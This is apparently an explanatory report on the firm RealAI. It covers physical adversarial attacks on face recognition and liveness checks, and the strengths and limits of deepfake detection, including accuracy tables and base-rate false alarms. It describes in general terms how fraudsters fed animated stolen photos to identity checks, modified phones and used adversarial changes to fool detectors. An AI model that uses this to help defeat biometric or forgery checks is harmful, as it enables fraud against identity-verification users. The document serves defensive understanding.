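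Later work suggests that depth sensing helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient. *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* (2023) noted that existing attacks had a low success rate against real three-dimensional systems and proposed a stronger one using projected light. The same year, *DepthFake*, by Wu, Cheng and colleagues, described a way to get a two-dimensional photo past liveness checks that rely on a depth camera. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones have no depth system for faces, yet their face unlock meets Android's highest security class, according to Speight. A buyer who insists on a depth sensor would rule out some good phones and could still end up with a vulnerable one.

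### How serious the threat has proved

In the case Lan investigated, Shanghai prosecutors had charged a group with issuing more than 500 million yuan in false invoices through shell companies. To register the companies, the group bought other people's photos and identity details, animated the photos so that the faces nodded and blinked, and fed the video to the app in place of the camera's picture. The group did not use adversarial glasses to disguise one person as another, because the video already showed the right face. Zhang Xudong acknowledged that criminals at the time mostly attacked liveness detection with fakes, though he said the threat from adversarial examples was gradually becoming clearer.

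Simple fakes still worked five years later. Consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei tested 30 smart locks and opened three face-recognition models with photos, according to OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026). The results show that many attackers would have no reason to try anything as elaborate as RealAI's glasses, but they can't show that such attacks are rare, because consumer groups rarely test for them.

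Researchers have also become more cautious about what physical attacks can do. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that the real threat level of different attacks is hard to assess, despite the many methods researchers have proposed. The team included staff of Ping An Technology, part of a large Chinese insurance and banking group with practical reasons for wanting to know how serious the threat is.

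In 2024, Wang, Liu and colleagues at the University of Kansas listed more specific weaknesses in earlier physical attacks, which often used visibly suspicious patterns, were sensitive to their surroundings, or had limited success in practice. A suspicious pattern matters more in some settings than others, since a guard at an airport gate would notice RealAI's glasses, but a thief could wear them in private to try to unlock a stolen phone.

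Liveness detection is a more general obstacle. *ProjAttacker* (2025) reported that earlier physical attacks often failed it and struggled to impersonate more than one target. Researchers proposing new attacks have a reason to stress the flaws of old ones, but several separate groups have made much the same criticism, and it is consistent with how hard it is to fool two checks at once.

The researchers have responded by attacking both checks together. *ProjAttacker* uses a projector, which can put a pattern on a face without covering it. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* presents a black-box method that searches for a single altered image able to pass both the recognition model and the liveness model. One model can dominate the search, producing an image that passes it but fails the other, so the method balances their influence. The paper reports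 better results than earlier attacks. A liveness check therefore makes an attack harder, but a company can't rely on it permanently.

Researchers connected to RealAI continued this work after the phone test. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used textured three-dimensional shapes instead of flat patterns. Zhu Jun and Dong Yinpeng co-wrote the paper and listed RealAI as an affiliation. The paper presents physical attacks as a way to find weaknesses in face-recognition systems, which is also the best justification for the 2021 demonstration.

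### The protection RealAI offered

Kang reported that RealAI's researchers recommended that face-recognition apps add a module to check for adversarial examples during login. The company sold a similar tool as part of its commercial RealSafe platform, the software kit described earlier that alters incoming images to break up an attacker's changes. Little is documented about how RealAI adapted its protection to face recognition, and no public results are known for any of its products against the patterned glasses.

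The most useful evidence would be a repeat of the phone test with the protection switched on. It would need several targets, several attackers who knew about the protection, and a count of the honest users it turned away. If a bank handles a million face logins a day and the module wrongly flags 0.5% of them, 5,000 customers a day will have trouble logging in. People who wear unusual glasses would probably be among those flagged most often.

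Even a very good module would not have stopped the invoice fraud, because the animated videos showed the right person's face and needed no adversarial pattern. Preventing such fraud requires checking that the picture comes from the camera, and detecting synthetic video when it does not. Zhang Xudong recommended blocking phone emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer. Cao Liang, a security expert at the network company H3C, wanted phone makers to build in a module that prevents criminals from hijacking the camera.

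RealAI later gave face recognition less prominence when describing itself. The company introduction in its 2025 recruitment sheet highlights security for large models and the detection of forged content, but does not mention protecting face recognition. The company may still sell such protection, perhaps as part of a larger package.

The simplest defence for users is a PIN or fingerprint, as Which? recommends for the phones that failed its test. China's Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, in force since 1 June 2025, require organisations to protect face data with safeguards such as encryption, access control and intrusion detection. They also forbid making face recognition the only way to verify identity where another method would serve the same purpose, and require a reasonable and convenient alternative for anyone who declines it.

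## How RealAI's deepfake detection works and where it fails

RealAI sells deepfake detection to stop attacks like the Shanghai invoice fraud. It has launched DeepReal for organisations and RealBelieve for ordinary internet users.

### DeepReal and RealBelieve

DeepReal, launched in July 2021, judged whether images, including single frames of video, were genuine or forged. Hu's *Countering security concerns posed by latest AI technologies* lists DeepReal's intended uses as police investigation, cyberspace security, protecting personal reputations and preventing online fraud. According to 马, it needed 30 milliseconds per frame. At that speed, it would process a minute of video at 25 frames a second in 45 seconds, fast enough to keep up with a live stream. The hardware used to reach that speed is undocumented.

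It is unclear what a DeepReal customer saw on the screen. But in 2023 Xiao Zihao, a co-founder of RealAI, told Xinmin Weekly that the company's platform estimated how likely content was to be a deepfake and handled it accordingly. A bank could, for instance, let a low-scoring face through and send a high-scoring one to an employee.

RealAI opened RealBelieve for beta testing on 21 June 2024. Sun (2024) reported in *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* that users could upload text, images, video or audio. They could also install a browser plugin that scanned web pages as they browsed. During a video call, RealBelieve would check the faces on screen and raise an alert if it detected AI-generated content.

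Xiao told Sixth Tone that RealAI turned to consumers after OpenAI presented its video generator Sora that February. Development took three months, and most of the work was shrinking RealAI's existing detectors to run on a regular computer. Tang had left for Shengshu more than a year earlier and has no documented part in RealBelieve.

RealAI claimed that RealBelieve could flag content that was "over 90% AI-generated" within milliseconds. This could mean that AI made more than 90% of the content, or that the detector was more than 90% sure AI was involved. On the first reading, RealBelieve might not flag a face swap in a video call, because AI made only a small part of the picture.

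RealAI told Sixth Tone that AI fraud had cost 16.7 million yuan in 2023 and had already cost 185.7 million yuan by June 2024. But the Hong Kong video-conference fraud of early 2024 cost one company HK$200 million, or about 185 million yuan. If RealAI's total includes that case, the case accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold rise.

It is unclear whether RealAI still sells DeepReal and RealBelieve under their old names. In November 2026 Beijing Daily described the company's core business as detecting AI forgeries for organisations, without mentioning either product. RealAI checks faces for banks and government departments, develops AI agents that help police with casework, and assesses suspicious recordings for internet regulators. 可 described large-model systems as a new market for the company, so detection seems to be the established business.

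Ordinary people still had no automatic protection during live video calls, according to the same Beijing Daily article. The national anti-fraud app can check only pictures and videos that the user uploads, and most companies developing live warnings were still working with phone makers to introduce them. RealBelieve had promised live warnings more than two years earlier, but it probably never reached many people.

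### The clues a detector uses

In the 2023 interview, Xiao described a mixture of methods. The most general is to train a classifier. Developers collect genuine and forged recordings, label them, and train a neural network to give each one a score p between 0 (genuine) and 1 (forged). Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a forgery and 0 for a genuine recording. If the network gives a forgery a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the score is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and training changes the network more. The developers then choose the score above which the system raises an alarm.

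The network learns from examples what to look for, which is useful because forging tools leave marks that people can't see. But it may learn only the marks of the tools in its training data, so it can miss fakes from a new generator that leaves different or fainter marks.

Detectors can also look for traces of editing. A face swap puts a new face into an existing picture, and the two parts may differ in lighting, sharpness or the fine noise that a camera adds. Face X-Ray, a method from Microsoft Research Asia, looks for the boundary where the two images meet. Better blending makes that boundary fainter. A generator that makes the whole scene from a written description leaves no boundary, because it has no original picture to edit.

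Comparing frames helps because some tools forge each frame largely separately, so the edge of the face may flicker, or a detail may vanish and come back. In July 2026 Zeng Jinhua, an examiner at China's Academy of Forensic Science, showed the state broadcaster CCTV a forged video in which part of a tooth was missing and some hair briefly disappeared. Newer generators produce many frames together and keep details more consistent, so there is less flicker to find.

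Xiao's last clue was behaviour that makes no sense, such as going a long time without blinking. Most photographs show people with their eyes open, so a generator trained on photographs may rarely produce a blink. Developers can fix this by training on video. By 2026 the faces in Zeng's example did blink, but their eyes never fully closed, which Zeng could see only by going through the video frame by frame. Blinking is now a much weaker clue than it was in 2023, and the next generation of tools may remove it.

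RealBelieve also accepted audio, but RealAI has not explained publicly how it checks recordings. Forensic examiners compare the background noise that each recording device adds. They also look for a phrase that appears twice with exactly the same sound spectrum, since nobody says the same words identically twice. Both methods are good at catching spliced recordings but less useful when a cloned voice speaks the whole message in one go.

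### What 99.9% accuracy is worth

Xiao's figure of 99.9% on public datasets is believable, because academic researchers get similar results. In *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called F3Net on FaceForensics++, a standard collection made by altering 1,000 YouTube videos with four forging methods. F3Net scored 99.95% on that collection. Xiao's figure therefore doesn't show that RealAI's detectors are better than published academic ones.

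Shi and colleagues then made a harder test, called RedFace. They used nine commercial online services to produce more than 60,000 forged images and 1,000 videos from 7,411 clear photos of 1,023 celebrities. They checked the results by eye and kept the convincing ones. Several of the services did not disclose their methods, so the researchers, like a bank that receives a forgery, did not always know how a fake had been made.

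The table shows the percentage of images that each of six detectors classified correctly. The first column of figures covers the kind of data each detector trained on, and the others cover RedFace. Reenactment transfers one person's expressions to another person's face.

| Detector | Familiar data | Wholly synthetic faces | Face swaps | Edited features | Reenactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 98.78 | 49.22 | 36.70 | 58.52 | 71.13 |
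| CViT | 91.50 | 51.32 | 59.55 | 50.13 | 68.43 |
| F3Net | 99.95 | 49.40 | 51.06 | 48.88 | 57.51 |
| GramNet | 88.14 | 83.30 | 45.53 | 54.85 | 66.58 |
| DIRE | 98.95 | 79.66 | 72.72 | 74.22 | 81.26 |
| UFD | 98.00 | 44.15 | 67.95 | 59.10 | 52.00 |

F3Net, nearly perfect on familiar data, did little better than chance on most of RedFace. DIRE, which is designed to detect images from diffusion models, a common type of image generator, did best overall. Shi and colleagues think the commercial services probably use diffusion models. Most of the detectors lost less accuracy on reenactment, perhaps because those images came from videos like the ones in older collections.

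Some of these accuracy figures overstate how well the detectors work. Shi and colleagues also measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random forgery a higher score than a random genuine image, where 50% is no better than guessing. DIRE's accuracy on face swaps was 72.72%, but its AUC was only 56.75%. UFD's AUC on wholly synthetic faces was 10.76%, so it usually rated the genuine photo as more suspicious than the fake.

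Training on RedFace itself helped, but mainly with the kind of forgery in the training set. When Xception, CViT and F3Net were trained on one kind and tested on another, their AUC fell back to around 50%. Compression, which is common when people share images online, also weakened detection. Even when DIRE had been trained on reenacted faces, its AUC for them fell from 99.84% under mild compression to 35.68% under severe compression.

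RedFace is biased toward convincing forgeries, which makes it a harder test than a random sample from the internet would be, but fraudsters also choose convincing forgeries.

Newer generators cause the same problem. In *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%*, 刘 (2026) reported that an international team, including the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, made test videos with OpenAI's Sora 2 and found that earlier detectors again performed close to chance. The team's own method learned how faces move naturally from over 450 hours of video, then looked for movements that didn't fit. It caught nearly 95% of the Sora 2 fakes. This is a far more sophisticated version of Xiao's blinking test, and it doesn't depend on the marks left by any particular tool. It isn't yet suitable for real-time use, so it could not replace RealBelieve.

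### How RealAI deals with unfamiliar forgeries

Shi and colleagues did not test RealAI's product, and a company that keeps retraining its detectors should do better than a fixed academic model. Yang Jinwei, who heads RealAI's work on authenticating content, told Beijing Daily that a special team looks for new generators every week, tests the main ones and tries to reproduce how they work.

RealAI has also added a Bayesian neural network to its detector. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian network has a range of likely values for each weight instead. The system draws T sets of weights from those ranges, scores the recording x with each set, and averages the results:

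p(fake | x) ≈ (1/T) Σ p(fake | x, wₜ)

Suppose four versions of the network, each with different weights, score one video 0.52, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.49, and another 0.98, 0.03, 0.95 and 0.04. Both videos average 0.5, but the second video's scores vary widely. RealAI treats wide variation as a sign that the sample may come from an unknown generator or mix human and AI work. A client can have a person review such cases instead of relying on the score.

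This design is sensible, but all the versions were trained on the same examples. If a new generator leaves none of the marks they were trained to detect, they may all wrongly classify its output as genuine. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than Beijing Daily suggested when it reported that matching predictions give ample evidence that a sample is genuine. Zeng was more careful, telling CCTV that it is fairly easy to prove a recording fake but hard to prove one real. Even after trying every professional tool on the market, Zeng's examiners will say only that they found no sign of AI synthesis or editing.

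Forgers can also attack the detector directly. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection (Hybrid Attack)* describes invisible changes to forged faces that made detectors accept them as real, even when the attacker did not know how the detectors worked. RealAI's experience with adversarial examples should help it defend against this, but it has published no results for its detectors under such an attack, or for the Bayesian network.

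### The false-alarm problem

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 video calls are fake, and a detector catches 99% of fakes but wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It would catch about 10 fakes and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts would be correct.

Even if both figures rose to 99.9%, there would still be about 100 false alarms for 10 true ones. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of quality here, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.99% of the calls correctly.

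This is a serious problem for a consumer product like RealBelieve. At the same 1% error rate, someone who scrolled past 300 genuine photos a day would get three false alarms and would soon ignore them. RealBelieve looked for AI-generated content, not fraud, so correct alarms could also be a nuisance, since many AI-generated images on the web are harmless.

Simple checks may serve callers better. Mao Shan of Hongshan Ruida, a Beijing security-training company, showed Beijing Daily that a hand held in front of a swapped face looked half transparent. Mao suggested finding an excuse to ask the other person to touch their nose or move their hair. Some models can handle this, but they cost the fraudster much more. Zhu Daixiang, Hongshan Ruida's founder, advised people to hang up and phone the relative or friend back before sending money, which works however good the fake is.

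### Where detection is still useful

A smaller share of alarms are false when fakes are more common. If 1,000 of the 100,000 faces in the example were fake, the same detector would catch 990 and wrongly flag 990 genuine ones, so half its alarms would be right. A bank's identity check could plausibly see that share of fakes during an attack. The bank can also ask for better lighting or a second picture, and a false alarm only delays an honest customer.

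Banks have good reason to want this. Yang said that criminals had modified phones to get around liveness checks that flash coloured light on the face, then used face swaps to pass several companies' identity checks. Some groups abroad sell packaged attack tools, and once they have broken one verification system, they can attack every institution that bought that system. The wide sale of these tools also helps defenders, because RealAI's team can obtain a popular one and use its output as training data.

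Banks don't have to rely on detection alone. Yang pointed out that in the cases RealAI knew of, the victims' identity documents, phone numbers and card numbers had already leaked, and many victims had malware on their phones that stole their verification codes. A bank that also checks for an unfamiliar phone or a strange transfer may still stop the fraud when a fake face passes the face check.

Large organisations also need a way to narrow down what their staff review. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, another company, INTSIG (合合信息), showed a detector that checks hundreds of thousands of items a day at a state-owned bank, according to 扬子晚报's *WAIC探营｜能干了！AI能“看清”古画、“看透”骗局、“看懂”生意* (2026). There are no published error rates for it. But if such a detector flagged 1% of 300,000 items, employees would have 3,000 to review, which is a lot of work but possible.

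Human reviewers can't simply replace the software. According to the University at Buffalo's *Deepfakes Are Getting Harder To Detect—and More Dangerous*, fakes in low-resolution video calls can now reliably fool non-experts. In Zeng's demonstration for CCTV, two of the three people in a call were face swaps, but the real person looked the most obviously fake because of a worse picture. Reviewers therefore need good tools and other evidence, such as where a file came from. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu similarly wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate".

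Labels reduce the need to guess which content is AI-made. Xiao said in 2023 that many websites had begun to add them under Chinese rules, and he thought they would help the market for virtual presenters without reducing the presenters' commercial value. A company such as Shengshu can label every video it generates, but a fraudster running their own model won't, and somebody can crop a visible label out of a legitimate video. Platforms therefore still need detectors to find unlabelled material, such as the AI copies of celebrities that Xiao said RealAI could spot in sales livestreams.
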